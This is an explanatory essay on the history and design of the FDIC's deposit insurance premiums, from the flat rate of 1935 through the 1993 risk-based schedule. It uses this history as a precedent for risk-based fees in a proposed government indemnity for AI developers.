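# Risk-based deposit insurance premiums at the FDIC as a precedent for pricing AI risk

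## How deposit insurance is paid for, and why it is compared with insuring AI

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the US government agency that protects depositors when their bank fails. Congress created it in June 1933, and its insurance took effect on January 1, 1934. More than 9,000 banks had failed in the four years before that date, and nine failed in 1934, according to the FDIC's *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998). Coverage began at $2,500 per depositor, and the usual limit is now $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The insurance covers deposits such as checking and savings accounts, but not shares or bonds bought through the bank.

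Banks pay for this insurance through a premium, which US law calls an "assessment". Unlike with an ordinary policy, the bank pays the premium but its customers receive the payout, and the owners of a failed bank get nothing from the FDIC. According to *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), every bank paid the same rate for nearly sixty years. Since 1993, riskier banks have paid more. Few governments have spent as long trying to charge private firms according to the risk they pose.

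### What happens when a bank fails

The state or federal authority that chartered the bank closes it, and the FDIC becomes the receiver, which winds up the business. Usually the FDIC finds a healthy bank to take on the deposits, often with the branches and some of the loans, and customers carry on with accounts at the new bank. If the FDIC finds no buyer, it pays insured depositors itself. It then sells the failed bank's remaining assets. Suppose the FDIC pays depositors $1 billion and recovers $850 million from the loans and buildings. Its loss is $150 million, or 15 percent of what it paid.

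The payout comes from a fund that banks have already paid into through their premiums. *Deposit Insurance Funding* (Ellis 2013) argues for collecting this money before banks fail. Diane Ellis ran the FDIC's insurance and research division at the time, so she was defending the system as an insider, but her reasoning is sound regardless of her authority. If the insurer billed banks only after a failure, the surviving banks would cover the loss without any contribution from the bank that caused it. An insurer short of cash might also delay closing a failing bank, which has tended to make failures costlier.

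Banks' future premiums back the fund. The FDIC can raise its regular rates, and can also levy a special assessment, a one-off charge for losses already incurred. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* explains that it has been collecting one to recover the cost of protecting depositors above the insurance limit, as the law requires. Because premiums take time to come in and depositors want their money at once, the FDIC may also borrow up to $100 billion from the US Treasury to cover insurance losses. The law requires the banking industry to repay the loan over several years. A separate credit line covers cash shortages while the FDIC waits to sell a failed bank's assets. Ellis reports that the FDIC borrowed about $10 billion for this purpose after 1990 and repaid it from the sales.

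On paper, the industry bears the whole cost and taxpayers only lend money, but that depends on the industry being able to pay. A separate fund that insured thrifts (institutions specializing in mortgage lending) went bankrupt in the 1980s, and taxpayers paid roughly $125 billion.

The usual measure of the fund's strength is the reserve ratio, its balance divided by estimated insured deposits. At the end of 2025 the FDIC reported a balance of $153.9 billion and a ratio of 1.42 percent, which implies insured deposits of about $10.8 trillion. By mid-2026 the ratio had reached 1.48 percent, or about $1.48 for every $100 of insured deposits, according to an FDIC release that the bank-compliance service Compliance Alliance reposted. The ratio falls when banks fail or when insured deposits grow faster than the fund. If insured deposits rose by 10 percent and the fund did not grow, the ratio would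 fall from 1.48 percent to just under the 1.35 percent minimum set by Congress, even if no banks failed.

### A bank's yearly bill

A bank's premium is a rate multiplied by a premium base. Before 2011 the base was the bank's domestic deposits. Since then it has been the bank's total assets minus its tangible equity, which is the owners' stake excluding items such as goodwill that would fetch little if the bank failed. The base is therefore roughly the assets the bank has funded with deposits and other borrowing.

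The FDIC quotes rates in basis points. One basis point is 0.01%, or one cent a year on every $100 of the base. The FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) lists initial rates of 5 to 32 basis points for established banks from January 2023, before some adjustments. Chris Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, writes that this range still applied to small banks in mid-2026.

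A bank with $1.1 billion in assets and $100 million in tangible equity has an assessment base of $1 billion, so each basis point costs it $100,000 a year. It owes $500,000 a year at the lowest rate and $3.2 million at the highest. Leaving aside the adjustments, it could therefore save at most $2.7 million a year on its premium by becoming safer.

A small bank's place in the range depends on a formula that combines figures from its accounts with its CAMELS rating, which bank examiners give on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each of the six and then give an overall rating, which is a judgment and need not equal the average. The rating is confidential. When the FDIC began using it for pricing in 1993, it also restricted disclosure of each bank's risk class,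 as Garnett and colleagues note. Depositors therefore could not read a bank's premium as a warning, and any discipline the premium exerted had to come from the amount the bank was charged.

### What an insurer would charge for the risk alone

An insurer that wants to break even over the long run needs each customer to pay, on average, what that customer will cost. For a bank in a given year, that amount is the expected loss:

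expected loss = probability of failure × exposure × share lost

Exposure is the sum the insurer would have to cover if the bank failed, and the share lost is the share of that sum it would not recover by selling the bank's assets. Ellis describes how the FDIC has modeled its own possible losses using the same three quantities, estimated for each bank. The figures below are invented and assume, for simplicity, that exposure and the premium base are both $1 billion.

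| | Safe bank | Risky bank |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure in a year | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Exposure | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share lost | 10% | 20% |
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Premium rate that covers it | 1 basis point | 40 basis points |

The risky bank is twenty times as likely to fail, and its failure would cost twice as much, so its fair premium is forty times as high. That is a far wider spread than 5 to 32 basis points.

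The premium is easy to calculate once the inputs are known, but the inputs are hard to estimate. If the safe bank failed, the insurer would lose $100 million, equal to a thousand years of that bank's premiums. No one can observe a single bank long enough to tell whether its chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500, though its premium would be twice as high at 1 in 500. The insurer has to infer the probability from similar banks that failed. The FDIC has many such cases to draw on, because more than 2,900 banks and thrifts failed between 1980 and 1994 alone.

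An average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Ellis describes a distribution in which small losses are likely and very large ones are possible but rare. Banks often fail together from a shared cause, such as a fall in house prices, so a fund that collects exactly the expected loss each year can still run out of money in a year with many failures.

### What a single rate does

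Suppose the insurer covers nine of the safe banks and one of the risky ones. Its expected losses come to $4.9 million a year. If it charges all ten the same, each pays $490,000, or 4.9 basis points. Each safe bank then pays $390,000 more than its expected loss, and the risky bank pays $3.51 million less than its own, so the safe banks are giving the risky one a cross-subsidy. Before signing the law that created the FDIC, Franklin Roosevelt had opposed deposit insurance, as had his Treasury secretary and the senator in charge of banking legislation. According to the FDIC history, they objected partly because it would unfairly subsidize badly managed banks.

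Besides being unfair, a single rate can encourage banks to take more risk. Say one of the safe banks could move into riskier lending that would make it identical to the risky bank and raise its owners' expected profit by $3 million a year, before any change in premiums. The insurer's expected losses would rise by $3.9 million, more than the owners would gain. Under a single rate, all ten banks would share that increase equally. The bank that changed would pay an extra $390,000 and keep $2.61 million of its gain, while the other nine would pay the remaining $3.51 million. If each bank's premium equaled its expected loss, the bank would pay the full $3.9 million and lose money on the move.

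Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Garnett and colleagues write that under the flat-rate system, a bank could take on extra risk that other banks would ultimately bear, because all paid the same rate. Insurance also leaves most depositors with no reason to check how much risk their bank is taking. Without it, they would have reason to ask a reckless bank for higher interest or to move their money elsewhere.

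Besides charging risk-based premiums, insurers can inspect the banks they cover and stop them from doing dangerous things. Deposit insurance in the United States has nearly always come with some kind of supervision. Under a scheme Indiana started in 1834, member banks guaranteed one another's debts, with no standing fund and no premium set in advance. Every member bank had a seat on a board that could close any of them for mismanagement. No state-chartered bank failed there in thirty years, and the FDIC history credits the supervision, which the members had good reason to keep strict because they would have to pay if it was lax. This is only one state's record and could be luck, but it is a reminder that premiums may not be the reason when banks behave well.

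### The three jobs of a premium

US law requires premiums to reflect more than expected loss. A risk-based system must account for a bank's probability of causing a loss to the fund, the likely amount of that loss, and the fund's revenue needs, as the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) sets out. This wording dates from a 1991 law, quoted in Feldman's *A brief history of reserves and premiums* (1998). The first two elements make up the formula above. Revenue needs are separate because, after paying for a wave of failures, the FDIC must refill the fund however risky the remaining banks are.

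A premium therefore has to raise enough money to pay depositors, and it should also divide the cost fairly among banks and discourage them from taking risks at other people's expense. A schedule of rates can do well on one of these aims and badly on another.

If the fund in the example is low and the insurer adds 10 basis points to every bank's rate to refill it, the safe bank pays 11 basis points and the risky bank pays 50. The incentive to be safe is as strong as before, because a bank that turns risky still pays 39 basis points more. But the schedule is now a much worse way to share costs, because the safe bank pays eleven times its expected loss and the risky bank pays only a quarter more than its own.

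The insurer might instead worry about the risky bank. That bank's fair premium is $4 million a year, so if it earns only $3 million before paying, the premium would leave it with a loss. Garnett and colleagues note that a deposit insurer may hold down risky banks' rates for this reason, since too high a premium could help to cause the failure it is meant to cover. If the insurer caps the rate at 20 basis points, the nine safe banks have to make up $2 million between them, or a little over 2 basis points each, which they might hardly notice. The cap also cuts the penalty for becoming risky by more than half.

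Refilling the fund and discouraging risk also differ in timing. The FDIC can refill the fund after a disaster with a special assessment, and can even aim it at the banks that gained most from the rescue. But the assessment can hardly discourage risks that banks have already taken. To discourage risk, a premium has to rise while the risk is still building up, so the insurer has to spot the risk then.

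### The comparison with AI

Some authors, including Cristian Trout, propose that government indemnify AI developers against catastrophic liability. The state would pay for damage above some level, and in return each developer would owe a fee based on its risk. The fee would serve the same three purposes as a deposit insurance premium and require the same three inputs. Those inputs would be harder to obtain, because the losses are rare or have never happened, and there is no equivalent of 2,900 failed banks from which to estimate them. The fee would also be hard to maintain through long periods without losses, when a fund looks too big, a premium looks like a tax, and those who pay it ask the government to lower it. Banks did so with some success, and for about a decade from 1996 at least 90 percent of them paid nothing for their insurance. Deposit insurance provides a long record of how a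 government insurer set prices under uncertainty and how Congress and the banks influenced those prices, though it can't be used to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

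## One rate for every bank, 1934 to 1991

From 1935 until the end of 1989, the FDIC charged every bank one twelfth of one percent of its deposits a year, or 8.33 basis points. A bank with $1 billion in deposits owed $833,000, whether it held government bonds or lent to oil drillers.

The FDIC based this rate on past losses but left out the worst years. According to the FDIC's history, its staff calculated that covering depositors' losses from 1865 to 1934 would have taken about one third of one percent of deposits a year, or one twelfth of one percent without certain "crisis" years. In 1935 the FDIC's chairman, Leo Crowley, argued for the lower rate, saying recent reforms had made banks safer. The agency also wanted to protect banks' earnings while they rebuilt their capital. But an insurance fund exists largely for crisis years, so Crowley was betting that such years would not return, and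 none did for more than forty years.

### The rebates

Very few banks failed during the Second World War or in the decades after it. The FDIC lost an average of $366,000 a year between 1942 and 1970, and in 1962 it paid out nothing. By 1950 the fund held $1.2 billion, even after the FDIC repaid the $289 million that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks had put in to start it. Bankers complained that the rate was too high, but the FDIC was reluctant to cut it permanently because many people expected more failures in the 1950s. Congress settled on a rebate.

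Each year the FDIC took its premium income, subtracted its operating expenses and insurance losses, kept 40 percent of what was left, and credited the other 60 percent to the banks. In 1955, for example, premiums came to $151.5 million and costs to $9 million. That left $142.5 million, of which the banks got back about $85 million, and their effective rate fell to 3.7 basis points. The banks' share rose to two thirds in 1960. From 1950 to 1980 the effective rate stayed between 3.1 and 3.9 basis points, except in 1974, when it reached 4.4.

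Under this formula, each extra dollar of losses reduced the rebate by at least 60 cents. Banks therefore paid more after a year of high losses, but a reckless bank lost the same proportion of its rebate as a careful one. In all, the FDIC gave back about $6.7 billion before the rebates ended in 1983.

Some politicians thought banking had become too safe. Wright Patman, chairman of the House banking committee, said in 1963, "I think we should have more bank failures."

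### Coverage grows faster than the fund

The reserve ratio peaked at 1.96 percent in 1941. It was still 1.50 percent in 1963 but had fallen to 1.25 percent by 1970, because insured deposits nearly doubled in those seven years while the fund grew by less than two thirds. When Congress raised the coverage limit from $20,000 to $40,000 in 1974, the ratio fell from 1.21 to 1.18 percent. When it raised the limit to $100,000 in 1980, the ratio fell from 1.21 to 1.16 percent. Both declines were small, even though insured deposits grew by 17 percent in 1980 and total deposits by only 8 percent.

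The new limit was higher than inflation justified. The $10,000 limit of 1950 would have been about $40,000 by 1983 if it had kept pace with consumer prices, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance in a Changing Environment* (1983). Congress raised the limit, despite the FDIC's reservations, to help banks and thrifts keep large deposits when savers could earn much more elsewhere.

### The failures of the 1980s

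In the same study, sent to Congress in April 1983, the FDIC judged its fund adequate for the present and probably for the future, as long as markets or the government supervised banks properly. Less than nine years later, the fund had a negative balance. The figures below, from the FDIC's history, show losses by the year the banks failed.

| Year | Banks failed | Loss on those banks ($ billion) | Fund at year-end ($ billion) | Reserve ratio (%) | Effective rate (basis points) |
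|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 11 | 0.03 | 11.0 | 1.16 | 3.7 |
| 1981 | 10 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 1.24 | 7.1 |
| 1982 | 42 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 1.21 | 7.7 |
| 1983 | 48 | 1.4 | 15.4 | 1.22 | 7.1 |
| 1984 | 80 | 1.6 | 16.3 | 1.19 | 8.3 |
| 1985 | 120 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 1.19 | 8.3 |
| 1986 | 145 | 1.8 | 18.3 | 1.12 | 8.3 |
| 1987 | 203 | 2.0 | 18.3 | 1.10 | 8.3 |
| 1988 | 280 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 0.80 | 8.3 |
| 1989 | 207 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 0.70 | 8.3 |
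| 1990 | 169 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 12.0 |
| 1991 | 127 | 6.2 | −7.0 | −0.36 | 21.3 |

Over these twelve years the failures cost about $32 billion, and banks paid about $21 billion in premiums after rebates. Interest on the fund's investments more than covered the difference. The fund still ended with a negative balance, partly because accounting rules required the FDIC to deduct losses on banks that it expected to fail soon. In 1991 it charged the fund more than $16 billion, far more than that year's failures cost. Konstas's *A Moving-Average Formula for Calculating Deposit Insurance Assessments* explains that many of the expected failures never happened and the FDIC reversed the charges. A year earlier, the FDIC had overestimated the fund's balance. A chapter that it largely drafted, reproduced by Tax Notes, put the fund at $9 billion for the end of 1990, more than twice the actual figure.

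The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, which insured savings institutions, also charged a flat rate and did much worse than the FDIC. Its members had made long-term mortgage loans at fixed rates, and they lost money when the interest they had to pay depositors rose sharply. Congress abolished the corporation in 1989 and put the FDIC in charge of a new fund for savings institutions. The government took on the old insurer's debts, while banks refilled the FDIC's own fund through their premiums, as a former official recalled in *History of the Eighties*, the proceedings of a symposium.

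### Higher rates and a fixed target

The 1989 law raised the banks' rate to 12 basis points for 1990 and 15 for 1991. It also set a minimum reserve ratio of 1.25 percent, the midpoint of a range that Congress had adopted in 1980. At the end of 1989 the fund was about $10 billion short of that minimum.

The law let the FDIC charge more if necessary, but limited any increase to 7.5 basis points a year. The FDIC raised the rate by the full amount, to 19.5 basis points for 1991. Congress lifted the limit in October 1990, and the FDIC raised the rate to 23 basis points in the middle of 1991. The rate had nearly tripled in about eighteen months, for safe banks as well as risky ones.

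Konstas points out that there was no accepted way to work out how big the fund should be. A fixed target can also make premiums swing widely. Konstas calculated that if the FDIC had had to hold the ratio at 1.25 percent every year, banks would have paid 32.3 basis points in 1988, 62.8 in 1991 (about 85 percent of that year's bank profits), and nothing in 1992. This is an extreme case of a procyclical premium, one that rises when banks can least afford it.

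### The argument over risk-based premiums

Subsidies between banks hardly mattered when banks were paying less than 4 basis points, but they began to matter as failures used up the rebates. In 1982 Congress asked the FDIC whether premiums could depend on risk. The agency answered in its 1983 study that the theory was hard to reject but a full risk-based system was impractical.

One reason for the single rate was that only about four banks a year had failed in the two decades before 1975, too few to support actuarial prices. The FDIC also worried that, because banks had no other insurer to turn to, pricing every risk would in effect let it decide which loans they could afford to make. And banks might respond to a crude measure of risk by moving into risks that it missed.

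The FDIC proposed a modest scheme with three classes: normal, high and very high risk. Most banks would be classed as normal, and the heaviest penalty would be losing the rebate. In the early 1970s that would have cost a bank about 5 basis points. By 1983 the rebate was worth little more than 1 basis point, and a year later there was none. The FDIC anticipated this and suggested that it might need the power to vary the premium rate as well as the rebate.

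The FDIC never got the power to charge risk-based premiums in the 1980s, because the law required a uniform rate. Garnett and colleagues trace the discussion through a federal task group's 1984 report, the FDIC's annual reports, and a July 1985 Senate hearing where the idea drew criticism. The Cleveland Fed (1986) called it one of the most widely debated topics in politics. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *Beyond the Bailout* blamed the thrift crisis on flat premiums and warned that the FDIC had the same flaw.

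The FDIC reviewed opponents' serious arguments in its next study for Congress, *A Study of the Desirability and Feasibility of a Risk-Based Deposit Insurance* (1990). If premiums depended on examiners' ratings, bankers would have a reason to hide problems from examiners, who rely on bankers' cooperation. Premiums based on bad loans would rise only after a bank had made the loans, when a large penalty might cause it to fail. Statistical models did little to solve this timing problem because they could not predict failures far in advance. The FDIC described a model, built on data from the end of 1983, that labeled about a fifth of banks high-risk. That group included about 90 percent of the banks that failed in 1984, but only about 60 percent of those that failed in 1985.

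### The FDIC's 1990 study

In the study required by the 1989 law, the FDIC recommended in December 1990 that Congress let it charge premiums based on risk. Its two main reasons were that safe banks were subsidizing risky ones and that every bank needed a financial incentive to control its risks. The FDIC called risk-based premiums "not a panacea" and no substitute for supervision or adequate capital. The main change since 1983 was the higher cost of failures.

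The study detailed one method, which would base the premium on a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, after correcting for bad loans. For example, a bank with $300 million in assets and $15 million in capital has a capital ratio of 5 percent. Suppose borrowers are behind on $10 million of its loans and, based on past experience, it can expect to lose half of that. If the bank has set aside $3 million for those losses, the FDIC would subtract the remaining $2 million from its capital, and the ratio would fall to 4.3 percent.

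Under the sample schedule, that correction would raise the bank's rate from 20.5 to 21.5 basis points. Rates ranged from 12 basis points for banks with ratios above 20 percent to 24.5 for banks close to insolvency. On $1 billion of deposits, the gap between the lowest and highest rates was $1.25 million a year. In the earlier example, riskier lending raised the owners' expected profit by $3 million, so even the full gap would not have deterred them. The FDIC knowingly chose modest penalties because it expected to detect most risks late, when banks were already weak.

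Private insurers were another possible source of prices. Under a bill from Senator Dixon of Illinois, each large bank would negotiate with insurers to cover 10 percent of the FDIC's risk from that bank, and the FDIC would base the bank's whole premium on the agreed price. Insurers would have good reason to judge the risk carefully because their own money would be at stake. The FDIC thought the idea deserved further study but was unsure whether insurers would take part on acceptable terms. Congress left the choice of method open when it required risk-based premiums in 1991.

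### How much of the loss was due to the flat rate?

The flat rate probably played a fairly small part in the later rise in bank failures, though it caused much of the unfairness in who paid. Banks had paid the same rate as one another since 1935, yet fewer than ten failed in any year from 1943 to 1974, so something else must have changed. In the 1983 study, the FDIC pointed to the end of the caution that bankers had learned in the Depression, and to the removal of rules that had shielded them from competition. On that account, the flat rate did little harm while that caution and those rules held risk down, and more harm once they were gone.

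The flat rate was also too low to cover losses, which was a separate problem. Losses from 1980 to 1991 averaged about 13 basis points of deposits a year, while the rate was 8.33 basis points for most of that time. A risk-based schedule that raised the same total would have left the fund just as short, unless banks had changed their behavior in response. The $6.7 billion in rebates, with interest, would have kept the fund above zero in 1991. The Cato Institute notes that the old law didn't require the FDIC to raise premiums after losses.

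Whether risk-based premiums would have changed banks' behavior depends on how the FDIC would have measured risk. The banks that failed had generally taken more risk than the survivors, with more of their assets in loans and especially in commercial real estate. But they had not generally been short of capital in the years before their regions went into recession. A premium based on capital, like the one in the 1990 study, would have given most of them little warning. A premium based on rapid growth or real estate lending might have done better, and so might a surcharge on new banks. About 16 percent of the banks chartered between 1980 and 1990 had failed by the end of 1994, roughly twice the share among banks that already existed in 1980.

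The $100,000 limit made it easier for weak banks to attract deposits, because brokers could divide large sums into fully insured pieces. But the limit may have mattered less than how the FDIC handled failures. The bank that acquired a failed one usually took on its deposits above the limit too, so even large depositors had little reason to avoid weak banks.

Late closure is a stronger explanation for the insurer's losses. The Chicago Fed argued in 1990 that insurance would cost almost nothing if regulators made banks raise capital, merge or close before their losses reached the insurer, and that regulators were subsidizing the weakest banks by failing to do so. The FDIC paid out $12.2 billion on the failures of 1988 and recovered only $5.2 billion, which suggests that many of those banks had been insolvent for some time. But regulators may not have known this, because many bank loans are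 hard for outsiders to value. Some of the delay therefore came from poor information rather than lax supervision.

Regional recessions determined where and when most of the failures happened. Farm prices collapsed in the Midwest, then oil prices in the Southwest, then real estate prices in the Northeast. More than 500 of the roughly 1,400 failures between 1982 and 1991 were in Texas. Higher premiums for banks that lent heavily to a single industry might have left fewer of them exposed to the fall in oil prices.

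## The 1991 mandate and the first risk-based rates

On December 19, 1991, with the bank fund about $7 billion in deficit, the *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991* became law. Congress ordered the FDIC to replace the single rate with risk-based premiums by January 1, 1994. The act also let the FDIC borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury to cover losses, up from $5 billion, and required regulators to step in earlier when a bank was failing.

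The FDIC had to consider the probability and likely size of its loss on each bank, including any risk from the type and concentration of the bank's assets and liabilities. Congress also required premiums to raise at least as much as a flat rate of 23 basis points, the rate in force in July 1991, until the reserve ratio reached 1.25 percent. The FDIC had up to 15 years to reach that ratio.

Congress also let the FDIC run separate systems for large and small banks. The FDIC could buy private reinsurance for up to 10 percent of its loss on a bank and base that bank's premium on the cost, much as Senator Dixon had proposed. While the fund was below its target, the FDIC could also cap rates, provided the cap was at least 10 basis points above the average rate.

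### Earlier action against weak banks

The Act's other main protection for the fund was prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls. Banks are sorted into five categories: well capitalized, adequately capitalized, undercapitalized, significantly undercapitalized and critically undercapitalized.

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and it can't expand until its regulator has accepted the plan. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan. This guarantee, which is limited to 5 percent of the bank's assets, puts some of the parent company's money at risk.

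If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, the regulator must go further, usually by making the bank sell new shares or merge, and by limiting the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator can also dismiss directors and senior executives, who can't receive bonuses without its written approval.

A bank becomes critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity falls to a threshold set by regulators, which must be at least 2 percent of assets. The regulator then has 90 days to appoint a receiver or to explain in writing, with the FDIC's agreement, why another action would work better. If the bank still hasn't recovered after about nine months, the regulator must close it, with a narrow exception for banks that are solvent and improving.

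Early closure could not eliminate losses, because a bank that reports 2 percent equity may have none if its loans are worth less than its accounts show, so the FDIC still needed premiums.

### Nine rates

The FDIC introduced its risk-based premiums on January 1, 1993, a year before the deadline. It first placed each bank in one of three capital groups, using the same ratios that trigger prompt corrective action:

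| Ratio | Well capitalized | Adequately capitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital to risk-weighted assets | at least 10% | at least 8% |
| Core capital to risk-weighted assets | at least 6% | at least 4% |
| Core capital to total assets | at least 5% | at least 4% (3% for banks with the top examination rating) |

Core capital is mainly the owners' equity, and risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe holdings such as government bonds. A bank had to pass all three tests to qualify for either of the first two groups. A bank that fell below any of the lower thresholds went into the third group, which the FDIC called undercapitalized.

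The FDIC then sorted the banks in each capital group by how worried supervisors were about them. Group A generally had examination ratings of 1 or 2, group B a rating of 3, and group C a rating of 4 or 5. The FDIC could also take other information into account, and a bank could appeal. The two steps produced nine classes, and Garnett and colleagues give the rates for each, in basis points of domestic deposits:

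| | A: healthy | B: supervisory concern | C: substantial concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Undercapitalized | 29 | 30 | 31 |

A bank with $1 billion in deposits, an examination rating of 3, and capital ratios of 9, 7 and 6 percent would count as adequately capitalized because its first ratio is below the 10 percent threshold. It would pay 29 basis points, or $2.9 million a year. Raising that ratio to 10 percent would save it $300,000 a year.

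The weakest banks had less to gain. An undercapitalized bank in group C would save only 1 basis point by becoming adequately capitalized. If it had $1 billion in both assets and deposits and needed $10 million of new capital to get there, it would save $100,000 a year, a 1 percent return on that capital. Prompt corrective action gave it a far stronger reason to raise capital.

The FDIC announced the rates in September 1992 and projected that about 75 percent of the 12,000 banks in the bank fund would pay the lowest rate. These banks held only 51 percent of the deposits, so larger banks were on average in worse shape. About 220 banks, or 2 percent, would pay the highest rate. The projected average rate was 25.4 basis points, about 10 percent more than before.

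That average was a political compromise. The FDIC's acting chairman, Andrew Hove, had wanted a 22 percent increase, according to American Banker's *Premium hike was a triumph of compromise*. The two board members representing the Treasury opposed a large increase, and Hove said he had settled for less to avoid getting none.

The system was also slow to reflect changes in banks' condition. In May 1993 the FDIC announced refunds for about 700 banks and thrifts whose capital ratios had improved in the second half of 1992, to correct what it described as a perceived inequity in how the system had started.

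### Designs the FDIC rejected

Most banks would pay the lowest rate, so they would save nothing by becoming safer. The FDIC asked for comments on a cheaper class for banks that posed minimal risk. Most of the 108 letters on the question supported the idea, but commenters disagreed about how to define the class. Some objected to using private agencies' debt ratings, partly because the agencies' incentives differ from the FDIC's. A discount for the safest banks would also have raised rates for all the others, including the weakest, and the FDIC dropped the idea.

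The FDIC wanted premiums to depend on both examiners' judgment and capital ratios. Some commenters wanted only objective measures, but the FDIC thought examiners learned more from regular contact with a bank than anyone could learn from its financial reports. It also wanted to use capital ratios because they gave a weak bank a clear target and an immediate reward for reaching it.

The FDIC chose not to use its new power to set up separate systems for banks of different sizes, because it did not want to charge different rates to banks with the same capital and ratings. Most commenters agreed, and most also preferred to keep nine classes rather than add more.

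The FDIC also considered a wider premium base of total assets minus tangible equity and subordinated debt (debt that a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other creditors). Under the existing base, banks paid premiums only on domestic deposits. The FDIC kept that base because it concluded that the change would shift a large part of the cost between small and large banks and complicate the move to risk-based rates.

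### How the rates compared with the failure record

Garnett and colleagues report how often banks in each class failed within five years, using classifications from 1985 to 2000 and failures through 2005. For the years before 1993, the FDIC worked out which class each bank would have been in. The figures cover only members of the bank fund.

They can be turned into break-even premiums by dividing each five-year failure rate by five and multiplying by the share of deposits the FDIC would lose in a failure. Assume that share is 20 percent. For the best class:

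0.77% ÷ 5 × 20% = 0.031%, or about 3 basis points a year

For the worst class:

28.84% ÷ 5 × 20% = 1.15%, or about 115 basis points a year

The table shows the five-year failure rate for each class, followed by the break-even premium in basis points.

| | A: healthy | B: supervisory concern | C: substantial concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 0.77% (3) | 2.67% (11) | 6.78% (27) |
| Adequately capitalized | 2.03% (8) | 5.51% (22) | 14.43% (58) |
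| Undercapitalized | 2.30% (9) | 7.10% (28) | 28.84% (115) |

On these assumptions, a bank in the best class with $1 billion in deposits had an expected loss of about $310,000 a year and paid $2.3 million. A bank of the same size in the worst class had an expected loss of $11.5 million and paid $3.1 million. Only two of the nine classes, the undercapitalized and adequately capitalized banks in group C, paid less than their expected loss.

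The 20 percent loss rate is only an illustration, and the failure rates cover some of the worst years since the Depression. At a 10 percent loss rate, all the break-even premiums would be half as high. But if both classes had the same loss rate, the worst would still need to pay 37 times as much as the best, whereas in 1993 it paid only about a third more.

The FDIC couldn't have had these failure rates when it set its premiums, but its own research soon led to a similar conclusion. A 1994 study estimated how long each bank open at the start of 1993 would survive and how much it would have to pay each year to cover the cost of its eventual failure. According to the FDIC, these annual payments differed by roughly 100 basis points between the best and worst classes.

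The failure rates also support the FDIC's decision to use examiners' judgments. Among well-capitalized banks, those in group C failed almost nine times as often as those in group A. Undercapitalized banks in group A failed only three times as often as well-capitalized ones in the same group, though there were very few of them. The schedule gave the two measures equal weight. A well-capitalized bank in group C paid 29 basis points, the same as an undercapitalized bank in group A, but was about three times as likely to fail.

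### Why the spread was only 8 basis points

One reason was that the fund needed money from sound banks. If the banks in the best class had paid only 3 basis points, the rest would have had to pay an average of about 44, instead of the roughly 28 they paid, to meet the 23-point minimum. Many of those banks had an expected loss well below 44 basis points.

But the need for revenue explains only why the lowest rate was so high, not why the spread between rates was so narrow. An equal surcharge on every bank would have raised revenue while keeping the full gap between safe and risky banks. The law also allowed a wider spread. The top rate was less than 6 basis points above the projected average, while any formal cap had to be at least 10 basis points above it.

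Bankers mostly wanted a wider spread. The FDIC recalled in February 1995 that when it asked about this before making the system permanent, 75 of the 96 commenters on the question were in favor. Its board agreed in principle but kept the 8-point spread because it feared the effect on weak banks.

### Would a fair price have sunk weak banks?

That fear had some basis. Raising the worst class's rate from 31 to 115 basis points would have cost a bank with $1 billion in deposits another $8.4 million a year. In 1991 the average bank earned 0.53 percent of its assets, or $5.3 million on $1 billion, according to the FDIC's *A Remarkable Turnaround*, and banks in the worst class were presumably earning less. If a bank with $1 billion in deposits had $40 million in capital, the increase would have used up about a fifth of that capital each year.

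The FDIC would also have gained little from charging a failing bank more, because each extra dollar it collected would have left the bank with one dollar less for the FDIC to recover after the failure.

In 1995, when the fund was nearly full, the FDIC planned to widen the spread between its lowest and highest rates to 27 basis points by cutting the lowest to 4 and leaving the highest at 31. Weak banks would pay the FDIC the same rates as before, but they might have to match the better terms that strong banks could then offer customers. The FDIC simulated the effect, assuming that weak banks' cost of funds would rise by the full increase in the spread. It expected very few additional failures, apart from banks that its supervisors already thought likely to fail.

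This is good evidence that the spread of 8 basis points was more cautious than necessary, at least by 1995. It doesn't show that weak banks could have survived a spread of 100 basis points, or even 27 in early 1993, when the industry had just begun to recover.

A more basic reply is that supervisors should restrict or close a bank that can't afford a premium equal to its expected loss. Keeping its premium low makes other banks pay for it to stay open, and delays in dealing with weak banks proved expensive in the 1980s. The 1991 Act gave supervisors the means to step in, and ordering a weak bank to stop growing is a much more reliable way to limit its growth than charging it more.

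The reply is strongest for banks that were almost out of capital. It would be too harsh as a rule for the whole worst class, since about 71 percent of those banks did not fail within five years. It also doesn't fully cover the adequately capitalized banks in group C, which paid 30 basis points when their break-even premium was about 58, but had enough capital to avoid the automatic restrictions. Regulators could impose some restrictions on these banks if they found unsafe practices, but were not required to, so a higher premium might have done some good.

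Undercharging the worst class cost other banks very little. If those 220 or so banks had held 2 percent of deposits, charging them 115 basis points would have lowered everyone else's rate by less than 2 basis points. The bigger problem was weaker deterrence. A sound bank with $1 billion in deposits that was considering more risk knew its premium could rise by at most $800,000 a year, even if it ended up in the worst class.

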